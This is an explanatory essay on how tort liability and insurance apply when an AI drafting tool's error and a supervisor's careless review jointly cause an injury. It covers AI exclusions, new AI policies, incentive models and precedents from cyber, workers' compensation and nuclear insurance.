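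The contractor's past review practice might decide the point. If its supervisors had always compared procedures with the manual, including those written by colleagues, approving one unread was dangerous in itself, since human authors leave things out too. If the contractor introduced the check only when it bought the AI tool, and supervisors reviewed nothing else, careless review could cause harm only through the AI's errors, and the contractor looks much more like the grandmother. Even with a long-standing review rule, the contractor's claim is reasonable but not strong, because California's supervision cases have mostly favored insurers.

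Two of Policyholder Pulse's other arguments seem less useful here. The first is that courts sometimes refuse to read an exclusion so broadly that it removes the cover the customer paid for. A contractor that uses AI only to draft procedures still has cover for dropped tools, careless welding and most of its other risks, so this argument better suits a firm that uses AI on every job, or the AI vendor, whose main product is excluded. The second is that adding an exclusion in 2026 suggests that older policies covered AI losses. That helps only if an older policy applies, and an ordinary general liability policy applies only to injuries that happen while it is in force. If the contractor used the draft in June, renewed with the exclusion in July and had the explosion in August, the June policy does not apply.

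### How the answer changes

In New York, where "arising out of" in an exclusion needs only a but-for link, the contractor would probably get nothing. Recovery would be nearly as hard in Illinois if its courts treated AI as they treat vehicles and required careless supervision to be the sole proximate cause. A Canadian court might be more generous, because the Supreme Court of Canada expects insurers to say explicitly that an exclusion applies even when a covered cause contributes to the loss. Under the English approach to equal causes, the exclusion would usually prevail unless the court found that the supervisor's lapse was the dominant cause.

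The table compares New York with California for some changes to the facts.

| Facts | New York insurer pays | California insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| The policy has CG 40 47 and the AI omitted the valve check | Probably nothing | In full if the lapse was independent, otherwise probably nothing |
| The policy has only CG 40 48 | In full | In full |
| The AI included the check and the supervisor deleted it | Probably in full | Probably in full |
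| The technician would have skipped the check whatever the draft contained | Probably in full | Probably in full |
| The AI ranks parts by risk of failure and cannot write anything | Probably in full, but disputed | Probably in full, but disputed |

The contractor has an odd incentive to prove that its own technicians always skipped the check. That evidence would remove the AI from the chain of causes, so the vendor would owe nothing, and the jury might put 90% of the fault on the contractor. The contractor would then owe $900,000, but its insurer would have to pay, which is better for the contractor than owing $600,000 with no insurance.

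The last row of the table depends on the meaning of "generative". Suppose the contractor's software is a model trained on sensor data that scores each part's risk of failure and drops the valve from the inspection list. The insurer could argue that a score is a "response". The contractor would answer that this reading makes every trained model generative, so the word adds nothing. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* distinguishes AI that processes data and makes decisions from AI that creates new content, which is the distinction the contractor needs. Since courts read unclear exclusions against the insurer, the contractor should win this dispute. The contractor would lose under Berkley's definition, which expressly includes predictions and recommendations. Policyholder Pulse suggests that Berkley's definition could even include machine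 assistance that companies have used for years.

### A complaint that never mentions AI

The tenant's complaint might allege only that the contractor carelessly failed to test a relief valve. That looks like an ordinary general liability claim, so the insurer would normally have to start defending it. Some states decide whether the insurer must defend by looking only at the complaint and the policy, while others, including California, also consider facts the insurer has learned from other sources. But the duty to pay damages depends on what actually happened, so the insurer can defend the contractor for two years, learn about the draft and then refuse to pay the award.

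Fenwick calls this dependence on how lawyers frame a case "classification risk". In a joint loss, it gives both the tenant and the contractor a reason not to mention the AI. The tenant wants to collect from an insured company, but suing the vendor for its 30% means describing the AI's error in detail. The tenant might gain a $300,000 claim against a young software company but put the contractor's $600,000 of insurance at risk.

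The contractor faces a similar choice. Blaming the vendor could reduce its share from $900,000 to $600,000, but the evidence it used would help the insurer prove that the exclusion applies. If the insurer then paid nothing, the contractor would have to pay the $600,000 itself, even though its defence had succeeded. Hiding the draft wouldn't solve the problem, since policies normally require the customer to cooperate with the insurer, and the contractor could lose its cover for concealing evidence.

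### Insurance written for AI

Some insurers now sell policies that expressly cover AI risks. Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB), owned by the reinsurer Munich Re, introduced one for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. It covers lawsuits over bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "due to the insured's use of AI". In one of HSB's examples, which is close to the boiler case, an appliance retailer's employee asks a chatbot how to install a dishwasher, and the result is a leak and extensive water damage. On its product page, HSB presents the policy as a way to fill the gap left by the ISO exclusions.

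The cover may be small. HSB sells it through other insurers, which add it to their own business policies. These insurers have full authority to accept customers for limits up to $100,000 (Jones, *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*). With that limit, the boiler contractor would have to pay $500,000 of the $600,000. The policy also covers defence and settlements, and if those costs count towards the limit, a $70,000 defence would leave $30,000 for the tenant. HSB has reason to be cautious, because its head of product, Timothy Zeilman, says the industry is only beginning to understand how often AI losses will happen (Insurance Business' *AI liability emerges as "the new cyber" for SMEs*).

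It is also unclear how easily contractors can buy the cover. HSB's launch was subject to regulators' approval. Jones lists the cover as available in all US states, but Insurance Business reported in August 2026 that no admitted product (one from a state-licensed insurer) replaced what the exclusions had removed.

Testudo, a start-up, planned to sell AI liability cover from the end of 2025 as a Lloyd's coverholder, a firm that can issue policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Big "I" describes Testudo's cover as including financial loss from AI errors, and bodily injury and property damage from "reliance on, or interaction with" AI outputs. The word "reliance" suits a joint loss because a firm that acts on an unchecked draft has relied on it. Testudo also said it would not require time-consuming audits.

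Testudo's policy is claims-made, which means it covers claims made while it is in force. If the contractor dropped the policy a year after the explosion and the tenant sued six months later, it would normally pay nothing, even though the contractor held the policy on the day of the injury.

Armilla is another Lloyd's coverholder with a dedicated AI policy, and AIUC is a start-up that combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. Shumaker warns that a policy sold as AI insurance may cover only a narrow part of the risk, such as a failure of model performance. If cover applied only when a tool became less accurate than expected, the contractor might get nothing for a tool that had left out the valve check in one of every hundred drafts from the start.

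Some insurers in Britain are adding AI cover to ordinary commercial policies instead of selling it separately, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. That is the simplest solution for a joint loss, because if one policy covers both the AI's error and the supervisor's lapse, nobody has to decide which predominated. But most companies have no such protection. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says that most have not bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

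### Conditions about human review

Neither HSB nor Testudo advertises a requirement that a person check the AI's output, but Shumaker expects more insurers to ask about human review before setting terms. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) advises companies to find out where review is mandatory. Insuraviews predicts that some future exclusions will not apply to AI use that a company discloses and can audit.

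The wording of such a condition would be critical in a joint loss. If it requires the contractor to maintain a written review procedure, the contractor can satisfy it even though the supervisor once ignored the procedure. If it requires a qualified person to review every output before anyone uses it, the insurer can argue that opening a draft for forty seconds was not a review. If that argument succeeded, the contractor would lose cover when a reviewer had been careless but keep it when a careful reviewer had missed a difficult error.

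A company's statements in its insurance application can cause the same trouble. If the contractor writes that supervisors compare every draft with the manual, but its records show that most drafts were open for less than a minute, the insurer may try to cancel the policy from the start for misrepresentation.

### When each insurer points to another policy

A contractor with general liability, professional liability and AI policies may still struggle to get a claim paid, because each insurer has a reason to say that another should cover it. Fenwick calls this "gap risk", because insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately and nobody checks whether the policies together leave losses uncovered.

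| Policy | Why the insurer might refuse | The contractor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | The injury arose out of AI, or approving a procedure is an excluded professional service | The supervisor's carelessness was a covered cause, and servicing boilers is ordinary trade work |
| Professional liability | The policy excludes bodily injury, or has an AI exclusion like Berkley's | There may be none, unless the policy expressly covers injuries from professional work |
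| AI liability | The supervisor caused the injury, not the use of AI | Approving and following an AI draft is a use of AI |

The general liability insurer and the AI insurer make opposite claims about the same explosion, and they should not both win. In California, the contractor could succeed against both, as Partridge did with his two policies. In New York, the broad reading of "arising out of" would defeat the general liability claim, but the same link to AI should bring the loss within the AI policy. The more serious problem is that the policy that pays may have a limit of $100,000 instead of $1,000,000.

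If nobody kept the AI's draft, the contractor would find it easier to claim on the larger policy but harder to claim on the AI policy, under which it would have to prove that AI caused the injury. Careful logs may therefore help a firm's general liability insurer refuse payment, though they would also help the firm recover from the vendor.

The vendor's insurance may also have a gap. Testudo planned to turn away AI developers and vendors on the grounds that technology errors and omissions policies already cover them, but such policies generally exclude bodily injury. If the vendor's general liability policy has CG 40 47 too, the vendor may have no insurance for its $300,000 share. If it could not pay, the contractor would have to pay that share under joint and several liability.

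A vendor could struggle to get cover even without an AI exclusion, because general liability policies cover accidents. In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against lawsuits over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, because they alleged deliberate acts (Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026)). An insurer might similarly argue that the boiler vendor deliberately sold a tool that did not compare drafts with the manual. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* criticises the ruling and notes that most courts still find an accident when someone acts on purpose but neither expects nor intends the harm. The vendor did not intend to leave out the valve check, so it has a better case than Meta had.

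The way HSB sells its AI cover could also recreate a conflict of interest from Hurricane Katrina, when one company often handled both a homeowner's wind claim and their claim on government flood insurance. HSB's partners add the AI cover to their own business policies, so one insurer may sell the contractor both kinds of cover, although HSB handles the AI claims itself. The partner owes $600,000 under the general liability policy if it classifies the explosion as a supervisor's mistake, whereas the contractor can claim up to $100,000 under the AI cover if the partner classifies it as an AI loss.

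## How uncertain blame changes the safety incentive in a premium

An insurer can make boiler explosions less likely by charging careful companies less. But in a joint loss, the company that could prevent the harm most cheaply may not be the one whose premium falls.

### How a premium rewards care

The large contractor whose supervisors catch 90% of the AI's dangerous drafts has an expected loss of $500,000 a year. Suppose for now that it bears the whole loss and could halve it by spending $150,000 a year. Without insurance, that spending would save it $250,000 a year in damages, for a net gain of $100,000.

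With full insurance, the contractor's decision depends on whether the insurer can observe the precaution. If the insurer can confirm it, it can cut the premium from $500,000 to $250,000 (leaving out its own costs and profit), and the contractor still gains $100,000 after paying $150,000 for the precaution. If the insurer can't tell whether the contractor took the precaution, it charges the same premium either way, so the contractor would spend the $150,000 without saving anything.

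Shavell (2005) shows in *Liability for Accidents* that when insurers can observe care, policyholders choose the level that minimises the combined cost of precautions and accidents. When insurers can't observe it, policyholders generally buy only partial cover, and the losses they still bear give them some reason to be careful. In the example, the $150,000 precaution would pay for itself only if the contractor kept more than 60% of each loss, so the policy would have to pay less than 40% of each claim.

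Claim records are a poor substitute for inspecting the precautions. The contractor can expect an injury about every two years without the precaution and about every four with it. The precaution raises its chance of three injury-free years from about 22% to about 47%, so a clean record is only weak evidence of care.

### What the vendor and the contractor each save

Suppose there are two ways to halve the expected loss. The vendor could halve its tool's error rate for $150,000 a year. The contractor could raise its catch rate from 90% to 95% by paying a second supervisor $20 per draft to check all 10,000 drafts, for $200,000 a year. Because the error rate and the miss rate multiply, doing both would reduce the expected loss only to $125,000.

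| Precaution | Cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Better tool | $150,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| Second supervisor | $200,000 | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Both | $350,000 | $125,000 | $475,000 |

The better tool alone gives the lowest total. But if the vendor bears 30% of losses, halving the tool's errors saves the vendor only $75,000, so it declines. The contractor bears the other 70% (leaving out any fault by the tenant). A second supervisor would save the contractor $175,000 but cost $200,000, so it declines too, and the injuries continue.

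If the contractor has promised to reimburse the vendor for every claim, the vendor bears none of the loss and saves nothing by improving the tool. The contractor now saves the full $250,000 by hiring the second supervisor, so it makes the hire.

| Vendor's share of losses | Vendor saves by improving the tool | Contractor saves by adding a supervisor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $250,000 | Second supervisor |
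| 30% | $75,000 | $175,000 | No precaution |
| 70% | $175,000 | $75,000 | Better tool |

With these costs, neither company acts if the vendor's share is anywhere between 20% and 60%. The one-sided contract therefore produces a better result than the jury's 30/70 split, though it costs $50,000 a year more than fixing the tool would.

The vendor has more reason to pay for the improvement if it has other customers. If it had three contractors like this one, and the same $150,000 improved the tool for all of them, a 30% share would save it $225,000 and it would make the improvement. A vendor whose contracts leave it with no share saves nothing, however many customers it has.

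Even if each insurer prices its policyholder's share perfectly, most of the discount from improving the tool goes to the contractor, which did nothing. The vendor's premium falls from $150,000 to $75,000 and the contractor's from $350,000 to $175,000. The contractor could offer the vendor part of its saving, and any payment between $75,000 and $175,000 would leave both better off. But the contractor would need a way to verify the vendor's error rate, and a firm that clicked to accept standard terms is unlikely to get one.

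*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to longer supply chains. If several parties could reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to do too little to prevent it. In the book's example, a human supervisor faces liability for approving the last step, but whoever built the faulty search or memory component that caused the error faces none. In the boiler case, the builder might be a firm whose search software gave the drafting tool an outdated manual.

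### Why fixed shares weaken both companies' care

The two companies' shares of one loss can't add up to more than 100%, so if one company bears the full cost of its own carelessness, the other bears none of the loss.

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied this problem among people who produce something together. If they split everything the team earns, each gets only part of what their extra effort adds, so each has reason to free-ride. Holmstrom's remedy is an outsider who runs an incentive scheme that doesn't "balance the budget", so the members' total pay can differ from what the team earned.

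Applying that to losses would mean charging both companies in full. After a $1,000,000 injury, the vendor and the contractor would each pay $1,000,000, and half of the total would go to someone other than the tenant, such as the state. Halving the loss would then save either company $250,000, which is more than either precaution costs. One company would take its precaution, and the other would not, because half the loss would already be gone. The company that acts would not necessarily be the vendor, whose precaution costs less.

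Ordinary damages work differently, because the defendants' payments add up to the victim's loss. Kornhauser and Revesz show the effect in *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998) with two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. Both are strictly liable, and each pays in proportion to what it dumped. Each extra load does more damage than the last, and the other firm pays part of the cost. Both firms therefore dump too much, even if both can pay, whether their liability is several or joint and several.

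### How a negligence standard can restore care

Under a negligence rule, a company can escape liability altogether by taking enough care, so it has much more to gain from a precaution than its percentage share suggests. If courts knew which precautions were worth their cost, they would require the vendor to improve its tool and the contractor to check each draft once.

If the contractor complies and the vendor doesn't, the vendor is the only careless party and owes the whole $500,000. Spending $150,000 on the tool would remove that liability, so the vendor has a reason to spend it, whereas it would decline if doing so saved only $75,000.

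The companies also would not both choose to be careless. The contractor would save $200,000 by not checking drafts, and the vendor would save $150,000 by leaving the tool unchanged. But all 100 dangerous drafts would reach technicians, and the expected loss would be $5 million. No matter how a jury divided that loss, at least one company would owe far more than it had saved, so it would prefer to take care. The other would then owe the full loss caused by its own carelessness.

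Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, use this result to defend rules under which one defendant pays everything and can't recover any of it from the other. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, proves it for any way of dividing damages between two careless parties. The division doesn't matter because, in the model, both parties take due care, so no court has to divide damages. Injuries that happen anyway go uncompensated. In the example, tenants would bear the remaining $250,000 a year unless a strict product liability claim succeeded.

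The result requires courts to observe what each company did and to know what it should have done. It also requires a careless company to pay for the whole loss when the other was careful. Kornhauser and Revesz point out that this last condition can fail under several liability, if a careless firm pays only for its own part of the damage and the victim can't collect the careful firm's part. If jurors assigned only 30% of the blame to the careless vendor because a careful supervisor had also missed the error, the vendor would expect to pay $150,000, no more than the better tool costs.

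### When courts misjudge fault

A supervisor's lapse is hard to judge fairly. Shavell distinguishes a person's general habit of attention, which they can control, from their level of care at a particular moment, which depends partly on luck. A court sees that the supervisor opened one draft for forty seconds but may know little about the other 9,999 drafts, so a contractor with good review habits will sometimes lose a negligence case.

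Small errors in courts' judgements tend to produce too much care, because a little extra precaution then greatly reduces the chance of being blamed by mistake. The contractor might therefore add signatures that catch almost nothing.

Larger errors can have the opposite effect. Suppose courts find the vendor negligent in 50% of cases if it hasn't improved its tool and in 30% if it has. The table compares the vendor's expected damages with what they would be if courts made no errors.

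| Courts' accuracy and the vendor's payment when liable | Expected damages without the better tool | Expected damages with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, vendor pays the whole loss | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Often wrong, vendor pays the whole loss | $250,000 | $75,000 | $175,000 |
| Often wrong, vendor pays 30% | $75,000 | $22,500 | $52,500 |

The vendor would still spend $150,000 on the tool in the second row but not in the third. In this example, mistakes about fault and the sharing of damages do more harm together than either does alone.

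Unpredictable percentages are less of a problem. If a vendor expects half of juries to assign it 10% of the loss and the other half to assign it 50%, it expects to bear 30% on average. If it cares only about averages, it has the same incentive to be careful as it would if its share were always 30%. That incentive falls when the verdict barely depends on how careful the vendor was.

When courts are imperfect, the way they divide damages can matter. Golding finds that any sharing rule can still work if courts and companies have equally limited information, the courts' errors are small, and the courts adjust the standard of care to compensate. But companies usually know more than courts do about what a precaution costs. A rule that reduces a company's share as its care rises can then do better than a fixed split, though Golding warns that a badly chosen rule of this kind can do worse.

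The more-likely-than-not test for causation also weakens the incentive to take care. Shavell notes that a party whose chance of having caused the harm is always below 50% never pays, and so has no reason to reduce the risk. If a careful reviewer would catch only 30% of a tool's errors in a task such as complex legal analysis, the reviewer's firm faces little risk from a negligence claim if nobody reads the drafts, even though reading them would prevent almost a third of the losses.

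### The chance that an exclusion applies

The policyholder bears any loss that its insurance doesn't cover. With full cover at a flat price, the contractor that has agreed to bear the whole $500,000 gains nothing by hiring the second supervisor. If an AI exclusion certainly applies, the contractor pays all the damages itself, so it hires the supervisor because halving the damages saves it $250,000.

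Doubt about whether the exclusion applies weakens that incentive. At a 50% chance that it applies, the contractor expects to bear $250,000 itself, and the second supervisor would save it only $125,000. A $200,000 precaution would pay for itself only if the chance were above 80%. A contractor worried about a ruinous bill might take the precaution at a lower chance. The endorsement gives no incentive to a contractor that hasn't noticed it.

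If the insurer observes review and prices it accurately, the exclusion doesn't change the incentive. At a 50% chance, the contractor would save $125,000 in uninsured damages and $125,000 in premium, the same $250,000 as before. Exclusions therefore encourage care mainly where insurers don't already reward it.

They also reward changes that don't make boilers safer. A contractor could go back to procedures written by people, even if those contain more mistakes than the AI's, or it could stop keeping the AI's drafts.

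### Companies that cannot pay

A judgment-proof company lacks the assets to pay what it would owe. Suppose the exclusion applies and a court could reach only $400,000 of the contractor's assets. After a $1,000,000 injury, the tenant could collect at most $400,000 from the contractor. At an average of one injury every two years, the contractor's expected cost is about $200,000 a year. The second supervisor would reduce that by about $100,000, which isn't enough for this contractor to hire the supervisor, though a richer contractor would.

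*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a partial offset. A company might have lost the money it spends on care to a lawsuit anyway, so care is effectively cheaper for a poor company. If the contractor pays the $200,000 for the second supervisor out of the same $400,000, it can lose only the remaining $200,000 after an injury. Its total expected cost with the supervisor is then $250,000 instead of $300,000, still more than the $200,000 it expects to lose without one.

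A liability policy with accurate premiums would correct the incentive, because the contractor would pay for the full expected harm in advance. But this contractor wouldn't choose to pay $500,000 to insure against a cost of $200,000. As Trout notes, such a company has to be required to buy insurance.

Joint and several liability is another way to let the injured party collect from someone who can pay. Nguyen and colleagues expect their proposed exception for generative AI to make AI companies invest more in safety and insurance, though they accept that it may slow deployment. In the example, their expectation about safety holds when the contractor is insolvent. The vendor then bears the whole loss, so it improves its tool because doing so saves it $250,000. If both companies can pay, the vendor recovers the contractor's share, and improving the tool again saves it $75,000.

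Joint and several liability can also weaken a firm's incentive to take care. Once a firm's liability exceeds everything it owns, it pays nothing more for doing further damage. Kornhauser and Revesz show that a firm reaches that point sooner if it must also pay an insolvent firm's share, and it may then behave as if it were insolvent too. They call this a "domino" effect and conclude that neither joint and several nor several liability is always better when firms may be unable to pay in full. The effect could arise when a small contractor shares liability with a financially failing AI vendor.

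### When insurance reduces harm

The calculations so far leave out most of what insurers can do. They can inspect a company, advise it, make it bear part of each loss, refuse to insure it or make cover depend on particular precautions. Trout uses a model to examine whether such efforts outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the insurance start-up AIUC, but according to the article, the company did not fund the research.

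Suppose buying insurance leads the contractor to rush its supervisors, and their catch rate falls from 90% to 85%. Fifteen dangerous procedures then get through each year, and the expected loss rises from $500,000 to $750,000. If the insurer's inspections raise the catch rate to 92.5%, the loss falls to $375,000 and insurance has reduced harm overall, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. If the inspections raise the catch rate only to 88%, the loss is $600,000, and tenants would have been safer if the contractor had never bought the policy.

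Insurers can improve on the uninsured outcome only if something was already keeping care too low. Trout's list includes judgment-proofness, competitive pressure, the hope of a government bailout, and overconfidence. Whether insurers then make a difference depends on several conditions:

- **Policyholder:** a few large commercial customers are easier to monitor than many small ones.
- **Risk:** large potential losses justify more inspection, while unsettled law and fast-changing technology make it harder to know which precautions to pay for.
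- **Insurer:** specialists, and mutual insurers owned by their policyholders, tend to prevent more losses.
- **Market:** an insurer with few competitors keeps more of the benefit of making its customers safer.

A typical boiler contractor does badly on most of these. It buys a modest policy from a general insurer, and nobody yet knows how courts will read the AI exclusion. Trout expects the most from insurance against catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and less from insurance against routine accidents.

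A liability insurer pays only when its customers are held liable, so when blame is uncertain, it can save money either by preventing injuries or by helping customers avoid blame for them. Trout considers blame avoidance the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail and thinks clear, strict liability makes it less tempting. In a joint loss, the contractor's insurer might get more for its money from a lawyer who can shift 20 percentage points of fault to the vendor than from a second supervisor.

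Trout concedes that insurers may struggle to tell how safe an individual AI company is. They can still charge by size or industry, but this affects how much of an activity companies do more than how carefully they do it. A boiler insurer that charged by the number of AI drafts would give the contractor a reason to use fewer drafts, but not to check them more carefully.

For simplicity, Trout models accidents that only one party can prevent. In this model, the contractor's insurer could do everything right and still have no influence on the vendor's error rate, unless it also insured the vendor or could affect which tools its customers bought.

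### Insuring the ability to catch errors

In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) assumes that a firm's reviewers stay good at catching AI errors only if they keep practising, and that clients can't judge this skill from a polished report. A firm can show that it has the skill by promising to pay the client if an AI error gets through, since a firm with practised reviewers expects to pay less often.

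In Bauer's invented scenario, the AI fails in 25% of jobs. A practised firm catches 83.8% of the failures and an unpractised one 17.3%, and a client can prove 60% of those that get through. If each firm promises $100,000 per proven failure, the practised firm expects to pay $2,430 per job and the unpractised one $12,405, so keeping its people in practice saves a firm $9,975 per job.

Insurance changes that saving because the insurer bases a firm's premium on its real skill only when an audit reveals that skill, and otherwise charges a standard rate. The table uses Bauer's formula and assumes that premiums are 25% above expected claims.

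| Arrangement | Saving per job from keeping people in practice |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $9,975 |
| Fully insured, no audits | $0 |
| 60% insured, no audits | $3,990 |
| 60% insured, audits reveal skill 45% of the time | $7,357 |
| 60% insured, audits always reveal skill | $11,471 |

The last figure is higher than the first because the 25% markup also applies to the unpractised firm's extra losses. Insurance weakens a firm's incentive to keep its reviewers skilled if the insurer never checks how the firm reviews, but it can strengthen that incentive if the insurer audits review well.

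Bauer also finds that an insurer wouldn't choose to audit. Audits cost money, and the benefits go to skilled firms and their clients. If the insurer charges a whole profession one rate, audits also stop it from overcharging the skilled firms. In the scenario, an insurer that never audits pays out only about 26% of a skilled firm's premiums, compared with 80% if audits always reveal skill. Even so, the best level of auditing for everyone combined reveals skill only 8% of the time. That result depends on an invented audit cost.

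Uncertain blame can lower the share of failures that clients can prove. If disputes over whether the AI or a person caused the error cut that share from 60% to 30%, every saving in the table would halve. AI exclusions instead reduce the amount that insurers cover. Bauer's predictions about exclusions, which nobody has tested yet, depend on whether insurers inspect human review. If they do, exclusions should narrow the range of jobs for which one guarantee can separate skilled firms from unskilled ones. If they don't, that range should stay the same, but the largest job that a firm can credibly guarantee should shrink.

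The model assumes that the AI's failure rate is fixed, so it can't account for a vendor improving the tool. It also assumes that audits are unbiased, but Bauer notes that an auditor using the same AI models as the firm could miss the same errors. No study has measured how catch rates change with practice, so the figures illustrate how the incentives work but don't estimate their size.

### The insurance cost of strict liability

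If courts can't reliably judge care, an obvious response is strict enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for the injuries its AI causes whether or not anyone was careless. Many tort scholars favour this because AI decisions are hard to explain, which makes negligence or a defect hard to prove.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that they have left out the cost of insurance. Geistfeld, a New York University law professor, leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. Many victims already have health insurance or other first-party cover. When a business's liability insurance pays for the same injuries, people pay for cover twice, once in their own premiums and again in the price of what they buy. Strict liability would make businesses liable for many more injuries, which would greatly increase this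 duplication.

In the boiler example, suppose strict liability leads the vendor to improve its tool, for a net gain of $100,000 a year. If duplicated insurance adds $120,000 a year to what tenants pay through rents and prices, they are worse off despite the safer boilers. Different figures could easily reverse the result. Health insurers can often claim money back from a victim's award, which reduces the duplication but adds legal costs.

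Geistfeld's argument is about cases where courts can't observe whether an AI company took care. An unexplained risk score fits that description better than a missing line in a procedure does, because anyone can see the omission by reading the manual.

Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, published a month later, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for physical injuries. Logue argues that health and disability insurers don't adjust their premiums for a customer's exposure to AI products, so relying on them gives nobody a reason to choose safer ones. The tenant's health insurer, for example, doesn't ask who services the boiler. Logue would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries caused by AI use, regardless of fault, under a scheme modelled on workers' compensation. For financial advice, Logue would keep fault-based rules for most errors, because market losses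 affect many people at once and insurers can't spread them.

A no-fault scheme that covers both manufacturers and deployers would still have to divide each loss between them. With a fixed 30/70 split, acting would again save the vendor $75,000 and the contractor $175,000, too little for either to act. Trout prefers to put liability on one party, which gives that party the full incentive and the other none. If lawmakers chose the vendor, it would improve the tool, for a total cost of $400,000 a year. If they chose the contractor, it would hire the second supervisor, for a total of $450,000.

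## Whether insurers have made other risks safer, and what is proposed for AI

Insurers have covered dangerous new technologies for well over a century, and scholars still disagree about how often this has made anyone safer. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can act much like regulators. As Trout summarises their case, insurers inspect and coach customers, charge careless ones more, fund safety research and sometimes lobby for stricter laws. American car insurers were developing crash tests long before the federal road safety agency was. Insurers benefit from this work because they save money on any accident they prevent after selling a policy, and lower losses let them undercut their competitors.

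In 2022, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz questioned whether insurers make risks safer. They argued that an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge less because it didn't pay for the improvement. They accept that specialist insurers can be quite effective. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how often and under what conditions.

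In a joint loss, the relevant condition is how easily an insurer can trace the loss to its causes. The insurer needs to know who has to pay in order to settle a claim, and which precaution would have prevented the loss in order to reward care. It can know either of these without knowing the other.

### Cyber insurance

People in the industry mention cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and other computer failures, more often than any other precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that it did little to reduce customers' exposure to attacks, and that insurers will find many AI risks harder still.

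For years, American companies had to report few incidents other than breaches of personal data. Insurers therefore knew little about how often other attacks happened, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They assessed customers with long questionnaires, which might establish that a firm used a second proof of identity at login but not whether it had set this up properly. Most premiums depended on a firm's revenue or industry, so a firm that spent more on security often paid no less for insurance. Insurers that wanted closer inspections risked losing customers to competitors that didn't.

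Schwarcz and Wolff's point about lawyers matters most for a joint loss. After a cyberattack, the insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation, and some of them don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because an opponent could use the record in court. Suppose the boiler contractor's insurer told its investigator not to record that the supervisor had never opened the manual. That might save money on the tenant's claim, but the insurer would have no evidence for charging less to contractors whose supervisors open it.

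Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, responds that cyber insurers have improved. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC and so has a commercial interest in the question. Trout says insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information, and have agreed to require certain controls, including the second proof of identity. But Trout accepts the criticism of the lawyers, and adds that some of them have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the policyholder.

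The evidence that these newer methods reduce losses is thin. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for AI insurance written by people from insurers, universities and AI companies. It compares cyber insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims. The gap between the best and worst quarter of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware surged. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that disciplined insurers had fewer and smaller claims. But they ranked the insurers by loss ratio, so the best quarter was bound to look good. An insurer can also lower its ratio by raising prices, choosing safer customers or refusing claims.

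They also cite a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms and by about 250% across the economy. This is better evidence because it concerns losses rather than insurers' profits. It still can't show that insurance caused the difference, since firms that buy cyber insurance may be more careful anyway.

### Workers' compensation

Workers' compensation is Trout's main example of success. In the 1910s, American states began to make employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Insurers could no longer save money by proving that a worker had been careless, so they had more reason to send inspectors and safety engineers. Trout reports that injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945.

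That figure doesn't show how much insurers contributed. The period starts about a decade after the change in the law, and it includes the Depression and the Second World War, which changed what work people did and how experienced they were. Trout attributes the fall to better technology and safer practices, and factories may have bought newer machines for other reasons. An employer that had to pay for every injury would have wanted to prevent injuries even without an insurer's advice. A fairer test would compare similar employers with and without insurance, or states that changed their laws at different times.

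Researchers have made that kind of comparison for cars, because some states use no-fault compensation for road accidents and others rely on negligence claims. According to Trout, these studies have found no conclusive evidence that no-fault systems lead to more accidents. Nor is there any sign that they make drivers safer. Monitoring may improve safety more. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer track them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer, although they were safer than average to start with.

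### Nuclear power

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear power plants until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 channelled liability to the plant's operator, required the operator to have insurance and committed the government to help pay for the largest losses. If a supplier's faulty valve and a technician's missed inspection together caused an accident, the victims would receive compensation through the operator's cover without having to work out which failure mattered more.

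The insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premiums of those that do badly. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index the industry mostly keeps private. This suggests the pool can tell safer plants from less safe ones, which cyber insurers struggled to do with their customers.

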